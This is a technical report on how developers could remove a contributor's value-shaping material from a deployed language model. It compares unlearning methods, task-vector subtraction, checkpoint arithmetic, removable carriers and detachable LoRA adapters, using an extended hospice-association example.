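# Designing value interventions that contributors can revoke after deployment

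## Contributed values and four meanings of revocation

A language model is a program that continues text, and its developer can shape what it recommends, what it refuses, and whose interests it gives more weight when they conflict. A *value intervention* is a change meant to alter what a model favors or refuses, as opposed to what it knows. A *contributor* is a person or group outside the company who supplies material for the intervention by writing example answers, ranking replies, training small add-on components or drafting guidance. Revocation means that the contributor takes the material back once the model is in use. Deleting a contributor's example answers is not enough to revoke them, because the developer has already used them to adjust the model and deleting them does not reverse the adjustment.

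Machine unlearning, the research field closest to the problem, studies how to remove the influence of chosen data from a trained model. It grew out of privacy law and later expanded to cover copyright and dangerous knowledge. Its experiments therefore deal mostly with facts, names and pictures, and conclusions about values usually have to be inferred from them.

### Who contributes, and why they might leave

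OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped the company improve ChatGPT's replies to people in distress. Some wrote ideal responses, and others rated responses from the models. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a project in which about 1,000 members of the public in 19 countries ranked candidate answers to prompts on which reasonable people disagree. OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, and proposed changes based on the differences. It adopted some, postponed others and set the rest aside.

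Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried something similar in 2023. Its *Collective Constitutional AI* reports a public consultation, run with the Collective Intelligence Project, and a new model trained to follow the resulting values. More recently, the company met scholars and clergy from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. According to its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic hopes the talks will inform Claude's constitution (a written account of the model's intended values), Claude's training and the choice of behaviors to test.

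Some of these contributions would be easier to find again than others. A clinician's model answer is a file with an author, but a remark in a meeting that led someone to reword a paragraph of a constitution is harder to isolate. Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* describes participants in the Anthropic meetings who were not always clear on what was supposed to happen next. Fauria (2026), in *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion*, reports a related worry from Paolo Carozza, a legal scholar on Meta's Oversight Board, that developers who gather many traditions at once will blend them until each loses its defining characteristics. If he is right, withdrawal would be difficult even before any technical problems arise, because no separate contribution would remain to withdraw. OpenAI's two announcements and Anthropic's 2026 announcement explain how the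 companies gather input, but none describes a way for participants to withdraw it.

There are ordinary reasons to want one. A contributor may change its mind about the matter itself. It may find its material at work in a product it never had in view, or conclude that the developer has broken the terms on which it took part. A representative body may also lose its mandate, for instance when its members elect a new board. (Data-protection law gives individuals some rights of erasure, though how far these reach into a trained model is unsettled.)

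This report uses one hypothetical case throughout. A hospice association gives a developer 5,000 example conversations about end-of-life choices, such as whether to continue chemotherapy, when to stop returning to hospital, and how to raise the subject with a brother who won't discuss it. In nearly all of them, the assistant asks what the patient wants before it lists any treatments. The developer trains a model on the conversations and releases it. Over the next two years, the developer gives the model further safety training, some of it on suicide and drug doses. Then the association's members vote for a different position on end-of-life care, and the association withdraws.

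### Four places to keep a contribution

A model's *weights* are the billions of numbers, arranged in matrices, that it learns during training. Its *activations* are the intermediate numbers it computes from the weights and the current text and then discards. A contribution can act on the weights or the activations, or it can be text that is separate from both.

Fine-tuning stores a contributed value in the model's weights. The developer continues training the model on the contributed material, which changes a weight matrix W₀ to W₀ + ΔW. In supervised fine-tuning, each adjustment makes the contributed answers more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, which are scored, and the adjustments favor those with high scores. When the scores reflect human preferences, developers commonly train a second model, the reward model, to imitate the raters, so a rater's influence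 ends up in both models. Both methods combine all contributors' updates in the same weights, and nobody can tell from the total change which contributor caused which part.

A low-rank adapter (LoRA) also changes what the matrices do, but it stores the change separately. The model computes with W₀ + BA, where W₀ stays frozen and B and A are two thin matrices kept in their own file. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank-8 adapter, B and A together hold 65,536 numbers, compared with almost 16.8 million in a full ΔW. Expert modules also store the change separately, in larger trained blocks that an operator can switch on or off.

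In activation steering, the operator adds a vector αv to the model's activations h while it runs, without changing the weights. The direction v is often computed by subtracting the activations on one set of prompts from those on a contrasting set. The number α controls the strength, and setting it to zero ends the intervention.

Retrieval keeps the contribution as text. A search step picks passages d from a collection to suit the user's question x, and the model receives both in its context, the text it works from when it answers.

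In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) compare methods of adapting language models on several criteria, including reversibility, which they define as the extent to which someone can undo an adaptation without lasting side effects on the model. They rate fine-tuning as hard to reverse, and adapters, steering and prompting as easy. They say researchers rarely test reversibility because the assessment is often trivial. That is fair for a model that hasn't been trained further since the adaptation, but the hospice association withdraws after two more years of training. If it had supplied an adapter, the developer may have done some of that training with the adapter attached, or on answers that the adapter had shaped. Removing the adapter would not undo the changes from that training.

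A different question for text is how long a contribution lasts if nobody withdraws it. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) sorts 48 techniques by six properties, including what they change and how long the change lasts. It classes prompting and retrieval together as context injection, and notes that how long this lasts depends on whether the term refers to a single request or a maintained production setup. A guidance document in a maintained collection could remain in use through several generations of model weights.

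### What "revoked" can mean

The model before the association's contribution is *base*. Training it on the hospice conversations gives *base+H*, and the later safety training gives the deployed model, *base+H+S*. A fourth model, *base+S*, also matters, although nobody has built it. It would result from giving *base* the same safety training without the conversations.

**Suppression** means that the contributed behavior no longer appears, though its cause may remain in the model. The developer might add a standing instruction to begin with medical options, or train base+H+S a little further until the association's manner disappears from test conversations. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, separates methods that aim to suppress from those that aim to remove, and notes that suppression methods can intervene in the prompt, the activations or the output scores.

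Two studies indicate how much information can remain in a model after unlearning. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tested 12 unlearning methods on image classifiers by finding the internal features of a supposedly forgotten class of images and amplifying them while the classifier ran. For most of the methods, this restored recognition of the class at high rates. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a language model's final stage, the decoder, can become so insensitive to a concept that almost nothing about it is observable in the output. The amount of information about the concept in the hidden activations depends only on the earlier layers, and it stays above a fixed minimum whatever the decoder does. Neither study is about values, though the theoretical argument does not seem to require that the concept be a fact.

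**Rollback** returns the model to its exact state before the contribution. The developer loads its saved copy of base, and the conversations have no influence on those weights, which suppression cannot guarantee. Rollback also removes the two years of safety training done since then. For a chatbot that answers questions about drug doses, this may be worse than leaving the contribution in.

**Counterfactual removal** means producing the model that would exist if the contribution had never been made but all later work had been kept. In the hospice case, that model is base+S. *Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars* (Sweeney, 2026) sets up the same problem with a model that first learns private facts and then receives safety training tied to them. The target is a model with the same safety training and no private facts. Subtracting the original update from the final weights misses this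 target because the later training has altered what the update left behind.

*What If This Source Had Never Been Used?* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026), a paper on image generators, gives the most careful definition of exact removal. It treats model building as a procedure A(D, ξ), where D is the data of all contributors and ξ is the set of random choices made along the way, such as starting values and the order of examples. Removing a set of contributors B exactly means obtaining a model that gives the same output as A(D without B, ξ) for every prompt and every random draw during generation. The definition applies unchanged to language models, and it shows that "the model that would have existed" is well defined only once someone has fixed the procedure and the randomness.

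*Learned, Then Lost* (Speck and Shepard, 2026) shows in a small experiment how much depends on the randomness. Speck and Shepard trained 32 copies of GPT-2, an old and small language model, and in most of them replaced a single row of a single training batch early on. Fifty steps later, the models that had seen a fluent inserted passage predicted it slightly better than the models that had not. That advantage then decayed, but the weights did not return, and their displacement reached 44.1% of the distance between two runs that differed only in their random seed. A *residual effect*, any difference between the model after revocation and the counterfactual one, can thus persist in the weights after the behavior that revealed it has gone. Few contributors would care about such a difference, but it makes exact equality too strict a standard wherever contributors share weights, so someone has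 to choose a tolerance.

**Full withdrawal** extends counterfactual removal to copies and descendants. A descendant is a later model trained from the weights or outputs of an earlier one. Suppose the developer builds and deploys base+S, but a hospital group still runs a smaller model that the developer trained on base+H's answers in the first year. The main model now meets the counterfactual standard, but the withdrawal is incomplete. Copies of contributed data can also remain in use. OpenAI published the dataset from its public survey for other researchers to use, so a participant who withdrew today would have to reach everyone who has downloaded it.

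The kind of revocation a contributor needs depends partly on why it left. An association that has changed its mind may be content if the chatbot stops talking in the old way. If the developer broke the agreement, the association has good reason to ask for more than suppression, which lets the developer keep any benefits the conversations had elsewhere in the model. Counterfactual removal is a more demanding standard, but it can succeed without suppressing anything.

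### Three hard cases

Suppose that base already tended to respond as the association wanted. When a relative asked about stopping treatment, for example, it opened with a question about the patient's wishes 70% of the time, and training on the conversations raised this to 90%. Counterfactual removal brings the figure back to somewhere near 70%, depending on the effect of the safety training. A member of the association who tries the chatbot afterwards will still see it do what the association used to teach most of the time, and may conclude that the developer has cheated. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about copyright. It describes an image model that could still draw Mickey Mouse even though its training data held no in-copyright pictures of him, only personal photographs in which he happened to appear. Reducing the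 hospice figure to zero would also be a mistake, because it would remove a tendency that the association never supplied.

In another version, a nurses' college has contributed conversations that teach the same habit, and only the association leaves. The counterfactual model is trained with the college's material alone and may behave almost the same as the original. Murata and colleagues built image models that make this substitution easy to follow. Each source has its own adapter and a relevance score r for each part of the prompt. A source's share of that part is its score divided by the sum of all the sources' scores and a constant w₀, which reserves some weight for the base model. If w₀ = 1 and two sources both score 4, each gets 4/9, or 0.44. Removing one raises the other's share to 4/5, or 0.80, so the sources' combined share falls only from 0.89 to 0.80.

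By the definition, this is a correct removal. However, it complicates measuring what each contributor added, because removing either one alone seems to change little, while removing both would remove the whole effect. The definition also takes the remaining contributors' data as given. If the nurses consulted the association's conversations while writing their own, the association's material would remain in the nurses' data, and Murata and colleagues' test would not detect it.

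A contribution may also change behavior far from its subject. Conversations that reward deference to a patient's stated wishes might make a model slower to question a user's plan to put a pension into a single stock. An instruction about end-of-life topics would not change that. Counterfactual removal covers such effects by definition, but a developer without the resources to build base+S has to guess which behaviors to check. The evidence for such effects is indirect. Bogen and colleagues warn that removing a chosen set of facts can change a model's answers about seemingly unrelated ones in ways that are hard to predict, and Ostermann and colleagues note that reinforcement learning from human feedback often changes behavior globally rather than only at the target. Neither group measured how far a contributed value spreads. If it does spread, the developer may have come to rely on some of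 the distant effects, and the association's departure would remove those too.

### Why a value is harder to remove than a fact

Sweeney's experiment contains both kinds of target, which Sweeney had to score differently. The private facts were mostly random strings. To check whether one had been removed, Sweeney tested whether the edited model still ranked the true string above 31 decoys. A score of 0.5 means the model cannot distinguish the true string from the decoys. A score below 0.5 is no better, since anyone could reverse the ranking and recover the secret. The correct score is therefore 0.5, which is known in advance without reference to any other model.

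The model's tendency to refuse had no such fixed point. Sweeney took a margin m, the log-probability of refusing minus that of complying, and located the edited model between two others:

(m of edited model − m of deployed model) / (m of counterfactual model − m of deployed model)

A result of 1 means that the edit has moved the model all the way to the counterfactual one, and 0 means that nothing has changed. The formula is usable only because the models were small enough for Sweeney to train the counterfactual one as well. A refusal tendency differs from a contributed value, but both are matters of degree, and the correct degree after removal is whatever the counterfactual model would have shown.

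Bogen and colleagues distinguish *observed information*, which the training data literally contain, such as a phone number, from *higher-order concepts*, which a model abstracts from many pieces of data, such as "justice". Removal methods work on observed information. If a developer deletes all 5,000 hospice conversations from a dataset and retrains, the new weights will contain no trace of those texts. But the habit of asking first what the patient wants is not located in any one conversation, and the model can also learn it from other texts.

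The developer also cannot look for a wrong answer that should have disappeared. When a daughter asks whether her father should have another round of chemotherapy, an assistant can reasonably begin with his wishes or with the likely benefit of the treatment. Expert judgment does not settle the matter, since the clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with one another on whether a response was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. The association changed how often the model takes one acceptable course over another, and that change is visible only across many answers. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, distinguishing a rate of 73% from one of 70% requires about 3,500 answers from each model (at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power), and one of the two is the counterfactual model that the developer hoped to avoid training.

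## Fine-tuning: removal from shared weights

If the developer had trained the base model on the hospice conversations and done no further training, it could revoke them by subtracting the update ΔW from the weights. The two years of safety training complicate this because each later update started from weights the conversations had already changed. The deployed model contains some altered form of ΔW, and the developer has no record of that altered form.

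The most reliable remedy is to repeat the safety training from the base model without the withdrawn conversations. A developer that trains separate models on separate shards of its data has less to repeat. Because retraining takes a lot of compute, researchers have looked for ways to edit the trained model that approximate the result.

### Subtracting the update

*Task arithmetic* treats the difference between fine-tuned and original weights as a vector that an operator can add, scale or subtract. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on highly toxic online comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model still predicted Wikipedia text almost as well as before.

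The original GPT-2 Large had never received the toxic fine-tuning, so there was nothing to withdraw, and the subtraction pushed the model past its starting point in the opposite direction. The equivalent edit in the hospice case would make the chatbot ask about the patient's wishes less often than the base model did. A real withdrawal can overshoot in the same way if the developer subtracts more of the contribution than the deployed model still contains.

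A fine-tuning update also encodes more than the intended behavior. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports that subtracting the whole toxic task vector could not make Llama-2-7B much less toxic without harming its reasoning and general knowledge, because that vector shared components with the vectors of other tasks. The researchers estimated the shared part from seven other fine-tuned models, some trained on physics books or Roman novels. Subtracting only the remainder reduced toxicity and preserved accuracy.

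The hospice update probably has a shared part too, since a model also learns how long its answers should be and how to conduct a dialogue from 5,000 conversations. Leaving that part in place makes a better product, but it satisfies counterfactual removal only if the model would have learned the same things from the later training anyway.

### How later training moves an update

Sweeney's experiment has three phases. Training on public skills produces the weights θ_A, training on private facts (the memory phase) produces θ_AM, and safety training produces the deployed weights θ_AMS. In the hospice case, these correspond to base, base+H and base+H+S. The memory update is Δ_M = θ_AM − θ_A, and the target is θ_AS, which corresponds to base+S.

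Safety training can be written as a function T, which takes starting weights and returns final ones. The data, their order and the random choices are all fixed. Then θ_AMS = T(θ_A + Δ_M) and θ_AS = T(θ_A). If Δ_M is small, the two differ by approximately JΔ_M, where J is the matrix of derivatives of T at θ_A. It records how far each final weight moves when someone nudges each starting weight. Sweeney splits this product into JΔ_M = Δ_M + R. R is the displacement that the safety training has given the original update, and it would be zero if the update had come through unchanged. Sweeney calls it a *process sidecar*, and the proposed edit is

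θ_AMS − λΔ_M − γR

where λ and γ are adjustable numbers. Setting γ to zero gives ordinary task arithmetic, and setting both to 1 subtracts the whole displaced update.

A model with two weights shows the difference. Suppose the memory update Δ_M is (2, 1), and safety training halves its first coordinate and keeps its second, so the deployed model contains (1, 1). Subtracting Δ_M leaves (−1, 0), so the first weight is now wrong in the other direction. Here R = (1, 1) − (2, 1) = (−1, 0), and subtracting both Δ_M and R leaves (0, 0).

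Choosing a better λ doesn't solve the problem. Subtracting λ(2, 1) leaves (1 − 2λ, 1 − λ), whose first coordinate is zero at λ = 0.5 and second at λ = 1. The remainder is shortest at λ = 0.6, where it is (−0.2, 0.4), about 32% of the length of the original (1, 1).

The corrected edit is perfect in this example only because the safety training acts linearly. For real training, Sweeney proves that the ideal edit leaves an error at most proportional to the square of the update's size. Any scaled subtraction leaves an error proportional to the size itself whenever the safety training has changed the update's direction. Halving the update therefore cuts the bound on the ideal edit's error to a quarter, but only halves the error from scaled subtraction. The proof covers AdamW, a standard training algorithm, but it applies near θ_A and so gives little assurance about large updates.

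Later training can disturb an earlier update even when the two seem unrelated. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) analyzes why harmless fine-tuning, such as on math tutoring, weakens a model's safety behavior. The first updates may avoid the directions in weight space that safety depends on, but curvature in the new task's loss steers later updates into them. The paper derives a law in which the damage grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time multiplies the damage by 16. Although the paper studies safety behavior rather than revocable contributions, it suggests that a developer can't assume the association's update survived two years of training intact just because the two didn't overlap at the start.

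To estimate R, Sweeney runs the safety training again from θ_A − Δ_M and takes half the difference between θ_AMS and the result. In the two-weight example, the extra run ends at θ_AS − (1, 1) and the deployed model is at θ_AS + (1, 1), so half the difference is (1, 1), which is the correct value of R.

That extra run removes most of the practical appeal. It is as long as the original safety training, and a developer able to do it could instead start from θ_A and get θ_AS itself. Sweeney argues that an edit preserves features of the deployed model that come from its training history, such as the order of the data. But the developer already has to reproduce that order for the extra run, and could use it in a run from θ_A too. The theory is more useful for explaining why subtraction fails than for carrying out a revocation.

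The experiments support the explanation. Sweeney ran 20 trials on each of three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, training the same small adapter in all three phases to stand in for shared weights. In each trial, a validation rule picked one of 24 combinations of λ and γ. The chosen edits brought the refusal margin closer to the counterfactual model's than the best plain subtraction did in all 60 trials, by an average of 0.33 to 0.44 of the full distance. They also came closer in all 70 trials of a repeat experiment that used fresh data and added an 8-billion-weight model. Both methods left the private strings close to unrecognizable, so plain subtraction removed the facts about equally well but was worse at preserving what the model had learned afterwards.

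The validation rule would be hard to transfer to a contributed value. Among the edits that pass its checks on forgetting, skills and refusals, it keeps the one with the strongest tendency to refuse. More refusal was better in that experiment, but when an association leaves, neither more nor fewer questions about a patient's wishes would be better, so the rule would have nothing to maximize. The selected γ also varied widely between trials. For the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, it was 2.0 in 14 trials and −0.5 in the other six, but when the experiment was repeated, it was −0.5 in most trials. Part of the improvement evidently came from searching over combinations, beyond what the first-order theory predicts. Sweeney also leaves open the problem of repeated safety training, which the hospice developer has been doing for two years.

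### Using a saved checkpoint

*Revisiting the Past* (Rezaei, Saberi et al., 2025) proposes a form of subtraction that takes less compute, called Model State Arithmetic. Developers routinely save checkpoints, copies of the weights at different stages of training. The developer fine-tunes a checkpoint from before the contribution on the contributed data and records the change in its weights, the *forget vector*. The developer then subtracts this vector, multiplied by a constant α, from the deployed model's weights, and can also add a second vector, computed the same way from a sample of the data to be kept. The compute required depends on the size of the contribution, not on how much training came later.

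The choice of checkpoint matters because a model that has already learned the material changes differently when trained on it again. Rezaei and colleagues show this with Llama-3.1-8B. They first trained it on false information about well-known people and things, which lowered its accuracy on questions about them from 64.8% to 44.3%. Model State Arithmetic restored accuracy to 64.0%, compared with 44.5% for a task vector computed from the final model and 48.5% for negative preference optimization (NPO), a common unlearning method. This test is one of the closer analogues to revocation because it checks whether the model's earlier answers return.

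A second test gave weaker results. The researchers trained OLMo-2-7B on facts about 200 invented authors and then removed a tenth of the authors. A judge model compared each answer about the removed authors with the counterfactual model's answer, the true answer and several false ones. The counterfactual model's answer was the closest match for at most 45% of the questions after Model State Arithmetic, compared with 30% after NPO and 14% before any unlearning. A second retrained model with a different random seed would probably also score below 100%, so these percentages understate the methods' success by an unknown amount. Even so, University of Maryland's *UMD Team Develops Precise ‘Undo Button’ for AI Memory* goes too far in comparing Model State Arithmetic to a "surgically precise rollback tool".

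Rezaei and colleagues also tested removal after later training, which is the hospice developer's situation. They trained Llama-3.2-1B on the invented authors and then on about 20 million tokens (words and word fragments) of general web text. They measured forgetting on a scale where the counterfactual model scores 1. Unlearning with a vector from the checkpoint just before training on the invented authors scored 0.70. Using the checkpoint just after that training scored about one billionth, hardly better than no unlearning.

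This seems to contradict Sweeney, but the two experiments measured different things. A forget vector from the checkpoint just before the contribution is nearly the same as Δ_M, and Sweeney proves that subtracting a multiple of Δ_M is inadequate. However, Rezaei and colleagues mainly tested whether facts had gone, and their later training used unrelated text. Sweeney's later training concerned the same names as the private facts, and the damage appeared in the refusals learned during that training. The hospice developer's later training covered suicide and drug doses, which overlap with end-of-life care, so Sweeney's result is probably the better guide for that case.

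Model State Arithmetic can tolerate gaps between checkpoints. In the invented-author test, checkpoints saved hundreds of billions of tokens before the contribution still gave competitive results, although one from very early in training damaged knowledge about other authors that the model was meant to keep. The developer needs the contributed data to compute the forget vector, and won't be able to do so if the association insists that its 5,000 conversations be deleted on the day it leaves. A withdrawal agreement would therefore have to schedule the removal from the model before the deletion of the files.

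### Confining a behavior to a carrier

Lin, He and colleagues (2026), in *Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models*, prepare for removal during training. They write the model's weights as

W = W_base + M ⊙ ΔW

where M is a grid of zeros and ones, and ⊙ multiplies two grids entry by entry. If M is all ones, the result is the fully fine-tuned model, and if it is all zeros, the result is exactly the base model. Their training procedure looks for a grid with as few ones as possible that still preserves the behavior. They call the surviving part of ΔW a *carrier*.

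The procedure switches off whole rows and columns of ΔW while adjusting the remaining numbers. A loss budget keeps the error on the fine-tuning task from rising more than a set percentage above its level after a warm-up period. That percentage ranged from 1% to 50% in the main experiments. Adjusting the numbers lets the procedure zero much more of the grid. For refusals in an 8-billion-weight DeepSeek model, it zeroed 81%, compared with 28% to 34% when the researchers chose a grid without adjusting ΔW.

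Lin and colleagues then turn the behavior off without changing the weights. Their SFT-Eraser places 20 vectors ahead of the user's prompt. They optimize these vectors so that the carrier's activations and output resemble the base model's on the same prompt.

They tried this on three behaviors in four model families, with 5,000 training examples for each. The behaviors were answering "I don't know" to everything, refusing harmful requests, and writing in the style of Shakespeare. The first was the easiest. The carriers answered "I don't know" to 97.5% to 100% of prompts, and the trigger cut this to 1% or less.

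| Behavior | Model | Share of grid set to zero | Base | Fine-tuned | Carrier | Carrier with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate (%) | Qwen3-0.6B | 74.5% | 32.0 | 94.0 | 88.5 | 37.0 |
| | DeepSeek-8B | 81.4% | 47.5 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 56.5 |
| | Mistral-7B | 59.3% | 25.5 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 69.0 |
| | Vicuna-7B | 84.4% | 76.5 | 99.0 | 98.0 | 74.5 |
| Shakespeare score (0–5) | Qwen3-0.6B | 41.2% | 0.03 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
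| | DeepSeek-8B | 54.5% | 0.01 | 1.73 | 0.98 | 0.005 |
| | Mistral-7B | 50.5% | 0.07 | 1.75 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| | Vicuna-7B | 29.9% | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.04 |

The trigger returned Vicuna's refusal rate almost to its base level but left Mistral's far above it. It erased the Shakespearean style everywhere, though the carriers had kept only a third to two-thirds of that style before it was applied. The style trigger also lowered DeepSeek's score on a broad multiple-choice exam from 55.4% to 37.4%, well below the base model's 54.1%, so it removed the style without restoring the base model.

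The hospice association's habit lies somewhere between refusal and style. It depends on the subject, as refusal does, but also affects the order and tone of whole answers. If it behaves more like style, it will be harder to confine. In a series of runs on Qwen's refusals, a looser loss budget gave a smaller carrier, which the trigger reversed more completely but which imitated the original fine-tuning less closely. A contributor that wants its contribution to be easy to revoke may therefore have to accept a weaker version of it.

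The trigger achieves only suppression, because the carrier remains in the weights and any request that reaches the model without the 20 vectors gets the old behavior. Setting M to zero is an exact rollback. Neither is counterfactual removal if the developer has since trained the other weights with the carrier in place. In that case, setting M to zero is, in Sweeney's terms, the edit with λ = 1 and γ = 0. Lin and colleagues did not train their models further after building the carriers, so the size of the leftover effect is unknown.

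### Approximate unlearning, and how quickly material returns

Most unlearning methods train the deployed model a little more, with an objective that rewards forgetting. They need neither an old checkpoint nor a prepared carrier. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the common form of the objective as a weighted sum of three terms: a loss for the material to forget, a loss for the material to keep, and an optional penalty for moving far from the current weights.

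The methods differ mainly in the first term. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training to make the unwanted answers less probable. NPO treats each unwanted answer as the rejected answer in a comparison with no preferred answer. Representation misdirection (RMU) scrambles the model's internal activations on the unwanted subject.

None of these losses includes the counterfactual model. That may be acceptable for a password, which the model should just stop producing. Gradient ascent on the hospice conversations would reduce how often the model asks about the patient's wishes from 90%, but nothing in the loss would stop the decline near 70%.

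In Sweeney's comparison, gradient ascent on the 1.5-billion-weight model moved the refusal margin, on average, 43 times the intended distance in the wrong direction. That is −43 on a scale where 0 is the deployed model's margin and 1 is the counterfactual model's. NPO averaged −1.33 on the same scale. RMU hardly changed the margin, but it also left the private strings easy to recognize.

Researchers test how thoroughly a model has forgotten something by retraining it and measuring how much of the knowledge returns. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) examined versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had been trained to unlearn hazardous knowledge about biology and hacking. After modest retraining, the RMU version regained 27 percentage points of accuracy and a variant of it regained 30. Some other versions regained little, but unlearning had either barely changed them or severely damaged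 their general abilities.

*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) tracked the return of forgotten text over longer retraining, scoring how readily a model completes that text. After ten passes over a mixture of forgotten and retained examples, RMU models scored 0.999 and NPO models 0.820. The paper's own method, designed to resist this return, still reached 0.752. A single pass over the forgotten material weakened the forgetting produced by *BLADE* (2026), which had scored best of eight methods on one test before the retraining.

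This fragility may depend on which parts of a model's internal representations unlearning changes. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), existing methods mostly alter the dominant components, the directions in which the representations vary most. Further training easily reverses these changes, while changes to the minor components last longer.

A model that never saw the material can also learn it from training on it, so some relearning doesn't show that removal failed. A better test compares how quickly the unlearned model and a model retrained without the material learn it. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) makes this comparison using facts about the invented authors. Models unlearned by gradient ascent, by NPO or by training to answer "I don't know" relearned the facts rapidly. The paper's own method resisted relearning better, though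 not as well as retraining without the facts.

The hospice developer has no reason to train on the withdrawn conversations again, so a deliberate attack matters less to it than the accidental return of their influence. The evidence on this risk is mixed. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that a few forgotten or closely related examples completely restored the lost knowledge, but unrelated examples did not. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, indirect substitutes for the forgotten examples recovered far less than the examples themselves.

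*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports the most encouraging result, in which retraining a model on some of the removed facts brought back little of the rest. The researchers removed facts on five topics, retrained the model on two of them, and asked 60 questions about the other three. The model answered three questions correctly after 200 training steps and nine after 1,000.

All of these experiments removed facts. A habit might return more easily, since many other texts can teach it. Suppose the nurses' college contributes its own conversations a year after the association leaves, and the chatbot again begins to ask what the patient wants. The association has grounds for complaint only if the deployed model learned the habit faster than base+S would have from the same conversations, because that would mean some of the association's influence survived the unlearning. None of these studies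 made that comparison for a value.

The developer also cannot assume that further ordinary training will eventually remove the contribution. In *Forgetting is Not Erasure*, Chaudhury (2026) trained an image classifier on 50 classes and then on another 50, and its accuracy on the first set fell from 75.0% to 39.2%. Joining the early layers of the retrained model to the later layers of the original, with a small correction between them, restored accuracy to 72.1%. The original layers supplied much of that accuracy, and joining the models at the last stage recovered nothing, but the experiment shows that features useful for the first task survived in the early layers despite the classifier's drop in accuracy.

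### Withdrawing preference judgments

If the association had ranked pairs of answers instead of writing conversations, its rankings would usually be used to train a reward model, which would then be used to adjust the chatbot. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which adjusts the chatbot from the rankings without a separate reward model.

With a reward model, withdrawal has two stages. Suppose reply 1 opens with the patient's wishes and reply 2 with the treatment options. The association's raters prefer reply 1 in 90 of 100 comparisons, and other raters split evenly over another 100, so the pooled preference for reply 1 is 70%. Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability of preferring reply 1 is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards. A 70% preference gives a reward gap of ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85.

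Reinforcement learning then raises the chatbot's odds of giving reply 1. At the theoretical optimum, it multiplies them by e^(0.85/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. With β = 0.5, the factor is about 5.4. When the association withdraws and the developer retrains the reward model, the reward gap falls to zero, but the chatbot's odds stay 5.4 times higher until the developer repeats the reinforcement learning. DPO has no separate reward model to correct, but correcting the chatbot is no easier because the rankings' influence is still mixed into its shared weights.

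No published experiment appears to have removed one contributor's rankings from a reward model, or from a language model trained on them. Work that combines preferences with unlearning usually has a different purpose. *CALIBURN* (2026), like NPO, uses preference optimization to make a model forget. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) do the reverse in *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment*, unlearning examples of bad answers to make a model fit human preferences better.

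Feng and colleagues unlearned 150 randomly chosen groups of 32 bad examples, one group at a time, from a LLaMA2 model. Unlearning some groups improved the model's fit to human preferences, while others worsened it, and the size of the effect varied widely. If rankings behave similarly, a developer could not use the number of judgments a contributor had supplied to predict the effect of withdrawing them.

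Some of the methods for fine-tuning might extend to preferences. Lin and colleagues argue that their carriers would work for models trained by DPO or reinforcement learning, since the procedure needs only ΔW, but they leave testing this to future work. Model State Arithmetic could in principle compute a forget vector by applying DPO to an old checkpoint with the withdrawn rankings. Reinforcement learning is harder to handle this way because the model learns from answers it generates itself. The old checkpoint would generate different answers from the ones that shaped the deployed chatbot, so its forget vector might point in a different direction.

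## Low-rank adapters: removal by detachment

Suppose the hospice association had trained an adapter on its conversations and given the developer that file instead. The developer could then remove the contribution by running the model without the adapter. It would not have to estimate what the association changed, as it does after fine-tuning, unless it had merged the adapter into the base model or done other training with the adapter attached.

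### Why detachment is exact

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the method. For an input x, a layer with an adapter attached computes

h = W₀x + BAx

W₀ stays frozen, and because B starts out as all zeros, the adapter has no effect until training begins. To detach it, the operator leaves out the term BAx. The layer then computes W₀x from the same stored numbers as before, so the weights match the original bit for bit, whatever the adapter contained and however long it was in use. (Replies can still differ from one run to the next, since chatbots usually choose their words partly at random.)

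Keeping contributions separate in this way takes little storage. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues reduced the storage needed for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. By their estimate, a hundred adapters and one copy of the base model fit in about 354 gigabytes, while a hundred fully fine-tuned copies would need 35 terabytes. Removal is also easy. Hugging Face's *LoRA*, a documentation page for the company's adapter library, lists single commands that unload every adapter or delete a chosen one.

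### Merging and rounding

An operator can merge an adapter into the model by computing W₀ + BA once and storing the sum. The merged model runs as fast as one without an adapter. Earlier adapter designs added extra layers, which slowed a version of GPT-2 by 21% to 30% on short single requests in Hu and colleagues' tests. Hugging Face recommends merging adapters on the expert blocks of mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of these blocks for each word, because separate adapters can slow these models substantially.

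Hu and colleagues write that an operator can recover W₀ from a merged model by subtracting BA. That is true in exact arithmetic, but computers store weights with limited precision. The common format bfloat16 keeps eight significant binary digits, so its values are 0.0078125 apart just above 1 and 0.00390625 apart just below 1.

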